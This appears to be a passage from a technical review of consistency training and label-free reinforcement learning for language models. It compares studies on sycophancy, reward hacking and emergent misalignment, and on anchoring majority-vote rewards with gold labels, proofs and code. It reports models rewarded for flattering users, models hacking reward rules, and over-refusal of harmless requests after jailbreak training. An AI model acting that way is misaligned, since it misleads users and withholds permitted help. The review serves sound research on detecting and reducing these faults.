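| Fault | Runs | Runs in which it fell | Change, first five methods | Change, ACT | Change, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 175 | 63% | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 160 | 72% | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
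| Spurious correlation | 173 | 50% | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 174 | 25% | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

These add up to 682 runs, but Africa and Mani report 602. They appear to have counted 80 runs for ACT and BCT together, whereas their tables list 80 for each.

Sycophancy fell in only a quarter of the runs. In the rest, it rose or didn't change. The average rise under the first five methods comes almost entirely from Llama-3.1-8B, in which sycophancy rose by 19.8 points. In the instruction-tuned version of the same model, it fell by 0.2 points. Each figure averages 25 runs. The average rise over all five models was about 4 points, so the other three must have averaged a rise of less than one point. Some of them may have had little room to get worse.

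The difference between the two Llama models suggests that instruction tuning protects against this effect, but this is only one comparison. Results for the other faults were also less reassuring at 70 billion parameters. Reward hacking did not fall in any of ten runs and rose by 23 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Sycophancy fell in four of ten but rose by 8.2 points on average. These runs used only one random seed.

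### When choosing the best-scoring answer helps

Africa and Mani prove a proposition about methods that draw several answers and keep the one with the highest score. For sycophancy, a misaligned answer is a false one, so we can write their central quantity as

η(s) = the probability that an answer is false, given that its score is s

If η rises with the score, the selected answer is false at least as often as a random one, and drawing more candidates never reduces the risk. Selection reduces the risk if η falls with the score and leaves it unchanged if η is flat.

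Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score, and 60% of those are false, compared with 40% of the low-scoring ones. A single answer is false 50% of the time. The best of three has a low score only if all three do, which happens one time in eight, so it is false with probability

7/8 × 0.6 + 1/8 × 0.4 = 57.5%

With 16 candidates this rises to almost exactly 60%. If the high-scoring answers were more accurate, the same selection would lower the figure to 42.5% with three candidates and to 40% with 16. A developer can therefore estimate η on a small labelled sample before training to see whether selection would raise or lower the figure.

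In the experiments, η was mostly flat, varying by less than ten points between the lowest-scored and highest-scored answers. Selection can't move the rate of falsehood outside η's range, so it can't explain the largest changes. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, training on a single unselected answer per prompt reduced reward hacking by 15 to 22 points, depending on the method, while selecting the best of 16 answers reduced it by only 7 to 10.

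Africa and Mani therefore added a control. The model gave its single most probable answer to each prompt, with no scoring or filtering, and they fine-tuned it on those answers. This plain self-training reduced reward hacking in 70% of 20 runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, about as often as the consistency methods did. Average sycophancy changed by only −0.7 points, compared with rises of 4.2 to 7.8 points for four of the five methods. (Diverse decoding lowered it by 1.7.)

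They conclude that training on the model's own answers accounts for most of the reductions, and that scoring and selection contribute to the rise in sycophancy. The second conclusion has weaker support. In paired comparisons, only multi-view consistency had significantly more sycophancy than the control (p = 0.042, with no correction for testing several methods). Self-refinement and self-rewarding had the two largest average rises, but neither selects among candidates. η was also flat for sycophancy. Something in these methods may increase sycophancy, but the experiments don't isolate it.

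Their broader explanation is that consistency training strengthens coherent habits and weakens erratic ones. Sycophantic replies follow a template of validation and praise, while reward hacking takes many forms. When two Llama models of different sizes generated the training targets, the targets differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. They suggest that the result reverses at 70 billion parameters because larger models hack rewards more coherently. Under this explanation, a false answer that a model gives the same way every time would also be a coherent habit.

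### What the TruthfulQA scores can't show

Africa and Mani also ran TruthfulQA, which would test truthfulness more directly. Their appendix gives only the scores after training: 0.35 to 0.39 for the first five methods, 0.06 for ACT and 0.01 for BCT. Without scores from before training, we can't tell whether the models became more or less truthful.

The tables also conflict with each other. The scores for the first five methods cover 482 runs and average 0.37. A second breakdown, by base model, also covers 482 runs but averages 0.11. The scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, conflict in the same way.

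If the scores by method are right, the ACT and BCT models had stopped working properly. They averaged 28% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A score near zero on TruthfulQA may then reflect unusable answers more than false beliefs. The same damage could explain part of the large drop in reward hacking, because a model needs some competence to exploit a scoring rule.

The high TruthfulQA result from the search for coherent labels, described earlier, measured how well a model classified answers it was shown, not how often its own answers were true, so it doesn't fill this gap.

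### Targets from prompts without the user's opinion

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used BCT and introduced ACT. They started with models that had no deliberately induced fault.

BCT and ACT are the two versions of invariance training from the first section. BCT uses the model's own answer to a clean question, such as "What is 2 + 2?", as the training target for the version in which the user prefers a wrong option, so nobody has to write the right answers.

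ACT compares activations instead. If h is the activation vector at a given layer and token of the prompt, the loss is

L = average of ‖h(cued prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

where h₀ comes from the model before training. The average runs over all layers, but only over the final stretch of text that the two prompts share. Training on all positions made the model unstable.

Before trying ACT, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying activations from the clean prompt into the model while it processed the cued one. This raised the rate at which Gemma 2 2B avoided the user's wrong answer from 49% to 86%. Copying at only one layer raised it to 65%.

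They then trained five models on questions from three other datasets and tested them on MMLU. The first three columns of figures show how often a model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested. The last three show its accuracy when the user suggested nothing. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Avoids it: before | BCT | ACT | Accuracy: before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
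| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

After training, all four Gemma models gave in to users much less often, and their accuracy on clean questions mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, had less room to improve. BCT made it somewhat less sycophantic but lowered its accuracy by 1.2 points. ACT lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points, and the improvement in sycophancy was too small to distinguish from chance. Irpan and colleagues write that BCT did not harm MMLU performance, but their table supports this better for the Gemma models than for Gemini.

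*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, by Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), changes how the model learns from the clean prompt. BCT trains on a fixed set of answers, whereas on-policy consistency training (OPCT) lets the model answer the cued prompt itself at every step. A frozen copy of the original model then rates each token of that answer as if it were responding to the clean prompt. The training signal for token yₜ is

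δₜ = log P_current(yₜ | cued prompt) − log P_original(yₜ | clean prompt)

where both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens. Suppose the user has suggested option C, and the model gives C a probability of 0.8. If the frozen copy gives it only 0.1 without the suggestion, δ is ln 8 = 2.08, and training makes C less likely. Once the two probabilities match, δ is zero, whether or not C is right.

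Han and colleagues tested three models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the user suggested each of the three wrong options in turn. They also fine-tuned the models on fixed answers, as in BCT. They report how often a model gives the suggested wrong answer and how much of that rate the suggestion causes. The middle column is calculated from these two numbers.

| Model and training | Gives the wrong answer that the user suggests | Gives that answer with no suggestion | Same answer to both prompts |
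|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 16.5% | 6.2% | 84.3% |
| fixed answers | 12.9% | 6.3% | 84.6% |
| OPCT | 8.6% | 6.1% | 89.5% |
| Nemotron-30B, before | 18.8% | 5.5% | 78.4% |
| fixed answers | 12.0% | 5.4% | 86.0% |
| OPCT | 8.9% | 5.4% | 86.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, before | 10.9% | 5.3% | 86.2% |
| fixed answers | 8.7% | 5.4% | 87.6% |
| OPCT | 6.7% | 5.5% | 90.3% |

OPCT removed most of the errors that the user's suggestion caused, but it barely changed the error rate on clean questions. Each question appears with all three wrong options, so a wrong answer to the clean question matches the suggestion in one case out of three. The error rate on clean questions is therefore three times the middle column. For Qwen3-8B, this rate was about 19% before training and 18% after OPCT.

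Some of the corrected errors occurred because the model deferred to the user's prompt, not because it lacked the knowledge. One question asked which of four factors increases the risk of lung cancer, and the user added that a leading expert had chosen saturated fat. The untrained Qwen3-8B recalled the trial evidence against high-dose beta-carotene supplements but still answered saturated fat. The version trained on fixed answers did the same. After OPCT, the model answered beta-carotene. Consistency training could correct this error because the right answer was already available without the claim about the expert.

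### Training copies the target answers

BCT, ACT and OPCT make a model's behaviour on cued prompts resemble its behaviour on clean ones. If they succeed completely, the error rate on cued prompts becomes the error rate on clean prompts:

change in cued error rate = clean error rate − cued error rate before training

Training improves the model if clean answers are better, but preserves or spreads falsehoods if they are equally bad or worse. Even if OPCT had made Qwen3-8B fully consistent with the original model, its rate of giving the suggested wrong answer would therefore have fallen only from 16.5% to 6.2%.

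Differences in the training targets reconcile most of the evidence. Irpan and colleagues and Han and colleagues took their targets from models that usually answered correctly when nobody pushed them. Africa and Mani, who point out this difference themselves, took theirs from models they had trained to confirm whatever a user proposed, so the models' own answers often contained the fault.

Their explanation fits the methods that generate new targets better than ACT and BCT. In their example of a clean prompt, the user asks for a greatest common divisor without proposing one, so the model has no proposed answer to confirm, and the targets should contain little sycophancy. The damage suggested by the MMLU scores is another possible reason for the rise under ACT and BCT.

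Irpan and colleagues demonstrated copying more directly. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, had given to the clean questions. Gemini became more sycophantic, and its accuracy on MMLU fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When it was fine-tuned on its own answers to the clean questions instead, its accuracy was 89.1%.

But target quality doesn't explain everything. In a test on reward hacking in Llama-3.1-8B, Africa and Mani replaced half of the model's own targets with answers from another model. Answers from the original Llama-3.1-8B, without the induced fault, increased the reduction in reward hacking from 19.5 to 39.0 points. Answers from the much stronger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct shrank it from 24.9 to 2.4 points. A model may learn less from good answers that are unlike its own, though this test covers only one model and one fault.

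Unfiltered targets can also teach a model the sycophancy they are meant to remove. For two of their models, Han and colleagues generated one answer to each of 4,998 clean questions and used it as the target for every cued version of that question (14,222 versions in total). They did not remove wrong answers. If a clean answer is wrong and the cued versions cover every wrong option, the user suggests that answer in one version, and the target trains the model to agree.

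One of their printed examples shows this. The question is what a lighter object hue can lead to, and the user is confident that the answer is option D, "ability to see yourself in it better". The model had also chosen D without hearing the user's opinion, so D became the target. The dataset's rule is that users only ever suggest wrong answers, which makes this a lesson in confirming a falsehood. (D is arguably the best of the four options, so the answer key may be at fault.)

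Copying can also add true information. In another experiment, Han and colleagues gave the frozen copy a safety fact, such as that children under 24 months should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes, and trained the model to answer as if it had been given the fact too. On safety topics absent from training, this worked better than fine-tuning on fixed answers for two of three models, and about as well for the third. The facts came from health, safety and regulatory authorities, but δ would not have prevented the model from learning a false one.

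### Agreement as a reward for factual writing

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), by Tian and colleagues, is an early example of applying a consistency reward to longer texts. They split a model's biographies and medical answers into single claims and turned each claim into a question. The model answered each question repeatedly, and agreement among its answers counted as evidence for the claim. They then trained the model to prefer texts whose claims scored well. On topics held out from training, a larger share of the model's claims was correct than after ordinary training on human preferences.

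The share of correct claims can rise even when the number of correct claims falls. If a biography contains 12 true claims and 4 false ones, 75% are true. Removing three of each leaves nine true claims and one false one, so the share rises to 90%, although the reader learns three fewer facts. The change may still be worthwhile, but anyone judging it needs to know how many true and false claims were removed. Measures of agreement also give popular misconceptions a high score.

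In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the procedure that raised maths accuracy also gave science answers an emotional style. The procedure used the model's other answers as training targets, so the model picked up their style along with any useful information. Higher maths accuracy therefore doesn't show that the same procedure makes a model more truthful on other subjects.

### How scores improve without more true answers

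The jailbreak experiments show that training can make a model refuse too often. After BCT, Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with 2.9% of harmful requests on one test, down from 67.8%. But it also answered fewer of a set of harmless requests that looked dangerous, 73.1% compared with 98.1% before training. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding such requests to the training data would fix this.

In Han and colleagues' version of the experiment, gpt-oss-20b resisted every attack after BCT, but its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 62.6% to 3.5%. Guessing would have given about 25%, so the model must usually have failed to give a usable answer. After OPCT, its accuracy was 57.6%. But OPCT lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 80.8% to 59.2%.

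Hedging can have the same effect on a truthfulness test that counts only false statements. A general tendency to say "false" can also have this effect. For example, adding contradictions to Deductive Closure Training made a model reject both claims more often without raising its accuracy.

Missing answers can also distort the results, because Han and colleagues leave out responses from which they can't extract an answer when they calculate sycophancy and accuracy. Suppose a model gives the user's wrong answer to 150 of 1,000 questions. If training makes 80 of those responses unreadable, the measured sycophancy rate falls from 15% to 7.6% (70/920), even though the model gives no more correct answers than before. This risk applies mainly to gpt-oss-20b. For the other two models, the researchers read the answer from the probabilities assigned to each option, so they could nearly always obtain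 one.

Africa and Mani used another model to judge sycophancy, and it had to label every answer, even an incoherent one, as either agreeing with the user or correcting them. Their test for emergent misalignment counts refusals as well-behaved answers, but this had little effect because only 1.2% of a sample of about 509,000 responses were refusals.

A model can avoid the user's wrong answer and still be wrong, because most multiple-choice questions have other wrong options. A model that always picked a different wrong option would score perfectly on avoiding sycophancy and have zero accuracy. Sycophancy results therefore need to include accuracy, ideally reported separately for cued and clean prompts.

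Contaminated tests can make consistency training look more useful than it is. MMLU dates from 2020, and newer models may have learned its answers before the experiment. Suppose a model that sees no cue gets 90% of the test questions right, but only 60% of new questions. Training it to ignore cues could raise its cued accuracy to 90% on the test but only 60% on new questions. It would keep giving wrong answers to the other 40% of new questions, whatever the user said.

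An average can improve while the remaining errors become more stable. After OPCT, Qwen3-8B gave different answers to the clean and cued prompts in 10.5% of pairs, and it was wrong on about 18.3% of the clean prompts. Even if the clean answer was wrong in every pair with different answers, the model gave the same wrong answer twice in at least 7.8% of pairs. Before training, that minimum was 2.9%. The true share of repeated errors could have been higher than the minimum in both cases, so these figures don't prove that it rose. Sycophancy and accuracy rates alone would not show whether it did. A researcher would have to follow individual questions and count how many answers changed from false to true, from true to false, and from varying to consistently false.

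### The studies side by side

| Study | What training made consistent | Source of the targets | False answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa and Mani, first five methods | Samples, formats or drafts of an answer | Models trained to confirm users' answers | Confirmed 4.2 points more wrong answers on average (19.8 in Llama-3.1-8B) | No usable comparison |
| Africa and Mani, ACT and BCT | Clean and cued prompts | The same models | Confirmed 18.8 and 10.0 points more wrong answers | MMLU near chance after training |
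| Irpan and colleagues | Clean and cued prompts | Ordinary models on clean prompts | Gave the user's wrong answer 0.7 to 15.1 points less often | MMLU changed by −2.5 to +1.9 points |
| Han and colleagues, OPCT | Clean and cued prompts | Frozen copy on clean prompts | Gave the user's wrong answer 8.1% of the time, down from 15.4% | Clean accuracy nearly unchanged |
| Tian and colleagues | Repeated answers about each claim | The model's own texts, ranked by agreement | Smaller share of claims | Larger share of claims |
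| Qiu and colleagues | Answers to different questions | The model's own answers | Fewer on maths problems | Maths accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% |

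## Anchoring consistency to ground truth

Consistency training teaches a model to match its targets, whether they are true or false. To steer the model toward the truth, a developer needs an anchor, meaning outside evidence for choosing among equally consistent sets of answers. Gold labels are the obvious anchor, but proofs, program outputs, trusted documents and observed outcomes can also serve.

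### How many labels it takes

Suppose a model answers twelve yes-no questions in three groups of four, and each group has only two consistent labellings, one the reverse of the other. The first group asks whether Canberra is Australia's capital, whether Sydney is, whether the capital is on the coast, and whether it is inland. The correct labelling is yes, no, no, yes, and the common misconception that Sydney is the capital gives the reverse. The second group is about how much of the brain people use, and the third is about whether lightning can strike the same place twice. The answers in one group give no information about the answers in another.

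Consistency leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 candidates. Gold labels then narrow the choice as follows.

| Gold labels | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| One about Australia | 4 |
| Twenty about Australia (five people each answer all four questions) | 4 |
| One about Australia and one about the brain | 2 |
| One in each group | 1 |

Three labels settle all twelve questions if each falls in a different group, but even twenty labels settle only four questions if they all fall in the same group. Three questions picked at random cover all three groups only 29% of the time, and six cover them 91% of the time. Guaranteeing full coverage takes nine, because eight could fall entirely within two groups.

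Each label decides four answers, so a mistaken label makes all four false. If each label is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, three labels give a fully correct set 73% of the time. If three people label the same question in each group and the majority decides, this rises to 92%. The extra people don't help if they all share the same misconception.

Real questions are less connected. Ten thousand unrelated trivia questions form ten thousand groups, and each would need its own label if logic were the only constraint. A small gold set can still work because a model answers every question with the same parameters, so a few labels may favour a general habit, such as giving the true answer rather than the popular one. But the gold set must include some questions where those two answers differ.

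### Gold labels in label-free reinforcement learning

The simplest way to anchor majority-vote training is to use gold labels where they exist and the vote everywhere else:

r = 1[answer = gold label] if the question has one, and 1[answer = majority answer] if it doesn't

This is semi-supervised reinforcement learning. *DE-Venus* (2026) describes it, label-free training, and training on noisy labels as versions of one pipeline that differ mainly in how much reliable supervision they have.

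*TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this mixture on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives average accuracy (%) on six maths tests and on three tests of science and general knowledge.

| Training questions | Maths | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| 45,000 with majority vote | 38.2 | 52.4 |
| 1,000 with gold labels | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| 1,000 with gold labels, 3,000 with majority vote | 39.2 | 50.2 |
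| 1,000 with gold labels, 3,000 filtered by TraPO | 42.6 | 56.1 |
| 4,000 with gold labels | 43.1 | 56.7 |
| 4,000 with gold labels, 12,000 filtered by TraPO | 45.6 | 59.7 |
| 45,000 with gold labels | 45.5 | 57.3 |

The plain mixture did no better than the 1,000 gold labels alone. The labels anchored only the questions they covered, so the votes could still reward wrong answers on the other 3,000.

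TraPO therefore selects which unlabelled questions to use. On each pass through the data, it records the share of responses to each question that match the gold label or, if the question is unlabelled, the majority answer. It then uses cosine similarity to compare each unlabelled question's series of shares with the average series for labelled questions, and keeps only the closest matches for training. Suppose the labelled average rises from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6. A question whose majority share rises from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7 has a similarity of 0.997, while one whose share stays at 0.9 has a similarity of 0.93. The filter thus tends to exclude questions on which the responses mostly agreed from the start, including those the model most consistently gets wrong, but it would still accept a false answer whose share grew at the usual pace.

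The abstract of *TraPO* reports that its method with 4,000 labels beat training on all 45,000 labels on every benchmark, but the results table shows it slightly behind on AIME 2024 (24.3% against 25.1%) and AMC (60.0% against 62.0%). Full labelling was also easy to beat, since training on the 4,000 labels alone came within 2.4 points of it on maths. *GeoMin* (2026), which uses labelled questions to learn how correct and incorrect responses differ, likewise reports beating full supervision with 10% of the labels.

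*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies where to place the labels. The team trained three Qwen3 base models on maths problems, with gold labels for none, a fifth or all of the problems. The figures are average accuracy in percent on six maths tests.

| Gold labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority vote) | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, placed at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
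| 20%, placed by their system, CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| 100% | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Labels placed at random made almost no difference. CARE looks for questions on which a gold label would change the training signal most. If A is the list of advantages for a group of responses, the size of the change is

s = ‖A_gold − A_vote‖

Suppose nine of 20 responses give the same wrong answer and no other answer is as common. Then s is 8.2 if seven of the other responses are right, 6.9 if only one is right, and 4.5 if none is. When the majority answer is right, s is zero and the label adds nothing. A label is therefore most useful on a question where the model often gives the right answer but gives a particular wrong answer more often.

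Calculating s requires the gold label, so CARE predicts s with two small classifiers that use the model's activations, the lengths of the responses and the spread of answers. It keeps the majority vote where the vote seems reliable, requests labels where the predicted s is large, and drops the other questions. Dropping them matters too, because when the labels were placed at random, training on the labelled fifth alone worked better than adding majority votes for the rest. Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors resemble correct answers inside a model, so the classifiers are likely to have trouble detecting these errors. CARE may treat a stable misconception as a reliable vote and never request a label for it.

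Semi-supervised methods should also have to beat training on the same gold labels alone, which can be surprisingly effective. Rahman and colleagues trained models on eight maths problems with gold labels. By the time the training reward levelled off, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had gained 10.8. At the same step, models trained on 2,048 problems were no more accurate on average.

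### Votes propose, proofs decide

In some subjects, a program can check answers without an answer key. JURY-RL, built by Chen and colleagues, treats the model's most frequent answer only as a proposal. Language models translate the problem and the proposed answer into a formal statement and search for a proof, which is then checked by Lean, a program for verifying formal proofs. If Lean accepts the proof, the responses with that answer get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. Only one answer per question is checked, which reduces the computation needed.

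A failed check doesn't prove the answer false, since the translation or the proof search may have gone wrong. Giving every response zero would leave the model with nothing to learn from the question. JURY-RL instead uses a fallback reward, which sums to zero over the group:

majority answer: −cα + cα²

other answers: α(z − z̄) + cα²

Here α is the majority's share of the responses. For each dissenter, z is the share of the other dissenters who gave the same answer, and z̄ is the average of z over all dissenters. The constant c is 0.01. The next table shows the calculation for eight responses.

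| Answer | Responses | Reward if Lean accepts A | Fallback reward | Advantage under the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | −0.003 | −0.02 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0.086 | 0.84 |
| C | 1 | 0 | −0.248 | −2.42 |

The fallback barely penalises the unproven majority answer. It mostly promotes the runner-up and suppresses C, the lone dissenting answer, even if C is correct. It therefore still rewards agreement, but among fewer responses. If all eight responses give the same false answer, every reward is zero and the fallback does not correct it.

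Chen and colleagues compared several fallbacks. The figures are averages over nine benchmarks, in percent.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Proof; zero if the check fails | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proof; majority vote if the check fails | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| Proof; JURY-RL's fallback | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |

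JURY-RL did as well as training on gold labels on all three models. The method in the fourth row rewards the majority answer whether or not the proof succeeds, which makes it the same as plain majority voting. Yet it scored 4.4 and 7.3 points lower on the two Qwen models. Either the two set-ups differ in a way the description omits, or runs with identical rewards can end several points apart. If identical rewards can produce such different scores, the smaller differences in the table may not mean much.

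The checker was also less strict than the word "proof" suggests, because Lean can verify a proof perfectly and still accept a wrong answer if the formal statement doesn't match the original problem. Of the answers the checker accepted, 84.5% were right, and it accepted 88.0% of the right ones. The corresponding figures for a language model used as the judge were 75.9% and 96.1%. If 600 of 1,000 majority answers were right, the checker would accept 528 of them at these rates, along with about 97 of the 400 wrong ones. Plain voting would reward all 400. The gradient analysis of majority voting implies that the remaining 97 do little damage if their errors are unrelated, but more if the translator always mistranslates the same kind of problem.

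### Code, documents and outcomes

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) gives responses more weight in the vote when code confirms their answers. A language model turns each response into a short Python program, runs it and compares the output with the response's answer. If they match, the response gets ω votes; otherwise it gets one. Suppose nine responses give the same wrong answer and seven give the right one, and the code confirms four of the seven and none of the nine. The right answer then wins if ω is above 1.5. If the code confirms both answers at the same rate, the more common one still wins.

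With this weighting, accuracy was higher than with plain majority-vote training in all 15 combinations of five models and three maths tests. The gains were largest on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.8%, equivalent to one and a half of the test's 30 problems. On MATH-500, the same model rose from 73.0% to 74.6%, a gain smaller than the spread between runs. The code catches calculation errors, but it can miss a misreading of the question if the program repeats it.

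A trusted document can anchor factual claims that no program could check. *DecomposeRL* (2026) trains a model to judge claims against a supplied text, using gold verdicts for some claims and the majority verdict among the model's own responses for others. It justifies the vote on the grounds that most responses reach the right verdict when the document settles the matter. This seems plausible, because the model only has to judge whether the text supports the claim, not whether the claim is true. For the same reason, the anchor is only as reliable as the text. If an encyclopedia repeats the myth about the brain, the model learns to confirm it.

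Forecasts can be checked against what happens, which has the great advantage that nobody has to know the answer when the model gives it. Fluri and colleagues' consistency checks could show that two forecasts could not both be right, but an outcome can also count against forecasts that are consistent with each other. However, outcomes arrive late, and the evidence accumulates slowly. Suppose two consistent forecasters give 60% and 30% to each of a series of unrelated events, and 60% is correct. Each event that happens shifts the odds by 2 to 1 toward the better forecaster, and each one that doesn't shifts them by 7 to 4 toward the worse one. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the better forecaster takes about 16 events on average. Sixteen forecasts about the same election would count for little more than one, just as twenty labels about Australia do.

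### The penalty for drifting from the original model

Most reinforcement learning set-ups can include a penalty for moving away from the original model. This penalty is a weak anchor because, among consistent answer sets, it favours those the original model was already more likely to produce.

With a penalty of weight β, training can multiply the original odds of the rewarded answer by at most e^(1/β). *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis on the same formula. The table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which the most common wrong answer starts at 45% and the right one at 35%. The last column shows a separate case in which the rewarded answer is "0", which the original model almost never gives.

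| Penalty weight β | Wrong answer, initially 45% | Right answer, initially 35% | "0", initially 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 69% | 20% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 9% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | under 0.01% | 96% |

A penalty weight of 0.5 or more keeps the model from collapsing into "0", because the original model gives that answer such a low probability. No weight can put the right answer ahead of the misconception, because the original model ranked the misconception higher. A weight of 5 keeps the misconception from growing much, but it limits the growth of correct majority answers just as much.

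The weights used in practice are much smaller. Chen and colleagues set theirs to 0.005, which is so small that the formula allows almost any change that raises the reward. When He and colleagues tuned the penalty on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, along with the sampling temperature, batch size and number of responses, the model eventually lost accuracy under nearly every setting. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. At practical strengths, the penalty mostly delays collapse. Training on small datasets did avoid collapse, apparently because the changes were confined to the questions used in training.

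A model can avoid collapse without correcting its errors. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on one problem at a time, using its own confidence as the reward. The model's answer changed from wrong to right on two of the 25 problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in its original answer.

### When nobody can check the answer

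Anchors can cover some questions that people can't answer themselves, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. This partly answers the objection that anchors exist only for questions people can check, which are the ones where developers least need consistency training. He and colleagues give the example of integrals, where a formula may be hard to find but a computer can test a proposed one at a few points. Tests can check a program that its user could never have written, Lean can check a proof that no mathematician would have found, and the outcome of an event can contradict every expert's forecast.

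But many questions have no such test. No program can determine whether a historical explanation is right or whether a policy will do more good than harm over fifty years. He and colleagues also list methods that reward a model for predicting the next words of existing text. These methods never run out of material, but they anchor the model to what people have written, including their misconceptions.

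The remaining hope is that labels on easy questions will teach a model to answer hard ones truthfully. Some evidence suggests that the benefits of training carry over to other material. After Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on eight maths problems, it gained 10.5 points on a set of science problems that two similar models had solved only once in 16 tries. Yang, Zhu and colleagues combined 1,000 labelled maths questions with 1,000 unlabelled questions from other subjects. Their method, TraPO, scored 56.9% on the tests outside maths, compared with 57.8% when all 2,000 questions had gold labels. Training on the plain mixture without TraPO scored only 45.8%, below the 48.9% from majority voting with no labels.

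These results show that some skill transfers, but it may not be choosing truth over popular opinion. The untrained model scored 15.4% outside maths, and every kind of training raised this by at least 30 points, so much of the gain probably came from learning to reason at length and finish with a readable answer. In the three-challenges study, adding easy labels to unsupervised methods was not a reliable remedy.

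Even unlimited labels may not make a model truthful if they cover only easy questions, meaning those that people get right. On these questions, the rule "answer truthfully" gives the same answers as the rule "answer as a well-informed person would", so both rules fit every label. Consistency doesn't separate them either, because the second rule's answers are as coherent as the true ones. Training then favours whichever rule is easier for the model to follow, and the difference shows up only on hard questions, where nobody has labels.

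One labelled question on which T and H differ is enough to tell them apart if the label is certain to be correct. If such questions make up 1% of the pool, a random sample needs about 300 labels to have a 95% chance of including one. If labels are wrong 5% of the time at random, one such question shifts the odds toward T by a factor of 19. But if the labellers hold the common opinion, their labels will favour H.

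It would therefore help to use questions that people get wrong. TruthfulQA does this for popular misconceptions, so it can distinguish a model that answers truthfully from one that imitates common opinion, but not from one that imitates experts. Past scientific errors have a similar weakness, because the corrections are in the model's training data and it can answer correctly by imitating a present-day expert. Surprising outcomes that came after the training data ends are better suited, as are proofs of results that experts expected to be false. Both are scarce, and a rule that holds for elections or theorems might not hold for questions such as whether a model's own plan is safe.

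### Monitoring with a small gold set

Even a gold set too small for training can show whether consistency training is working, if the developer keeps it out of training and measures accuracy on it at regular intervals. At 70% accuracy, the margin of error is about 6 points either way with 200 questions and about 3 with 1,000.

Average accuracy over 200 questions can hide the errors that consistency training is likely to entrench. If 20 of the questions involve popular misconceptions and the model goes from getting 15 of those right to getting 5 right, overall accuracy falls by only five points, which is within the margin of error. Scoring those 20 questions separately would reveal the change.

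The most useful comparison is between agreement and accuracy. In He and colleagues' main experiment, majority-vote training at first matched or exceeded training on gold labels. Later the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so the reward alone would not have revealed the problem. Wang and colleagues found that the accuracy of the majority answers on the training questions declined continually before test performance dropped sharply, giving an earlier warning. Tracking this accuracy requires gold labels for a sample of the training questions, and the training itself must not use those labels.

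Developers can also use these measurements to decide when to stop training. Rahman and colleagues advise watching for a training reward that has levelled off while test scores stay flat, since more reinforcement learning is then unlikely to help. If accuracy has already peaked and fallen, the developer can return to the best saved version of the model. Wang and colleagues likewise state that their goal is the performance of the best version saved during training, and identifying that version requires gold labels.

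Picking the version with the highest score biases that score upward. If a developer saves 20 equally good versions and tests each on 200 questions, the highest score could overstate the true accuracy by up to about six points through luck alone. The bias is smaller when all versions are tested on the same questions, but the developer still needs a second gold set to get a trustworthy final figure.

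A different model can help decide which answers to check. Suppose two models from different companies answer 1,000 questions and disagree on 200. Each disagreement contains at least one error, so these questions are a good use of gold labels. But models share many errors, and those will be among the 800 answers on which they agree, so some labels should go to a random sample of the 800. If 30 sampled answers all turn out to be right, the error rate among the 800 is probably below 10%, but there could still be as many as 80 shared falsehoods. Lowering that limit to 1% would require checking about 300 answers and finding no errors.
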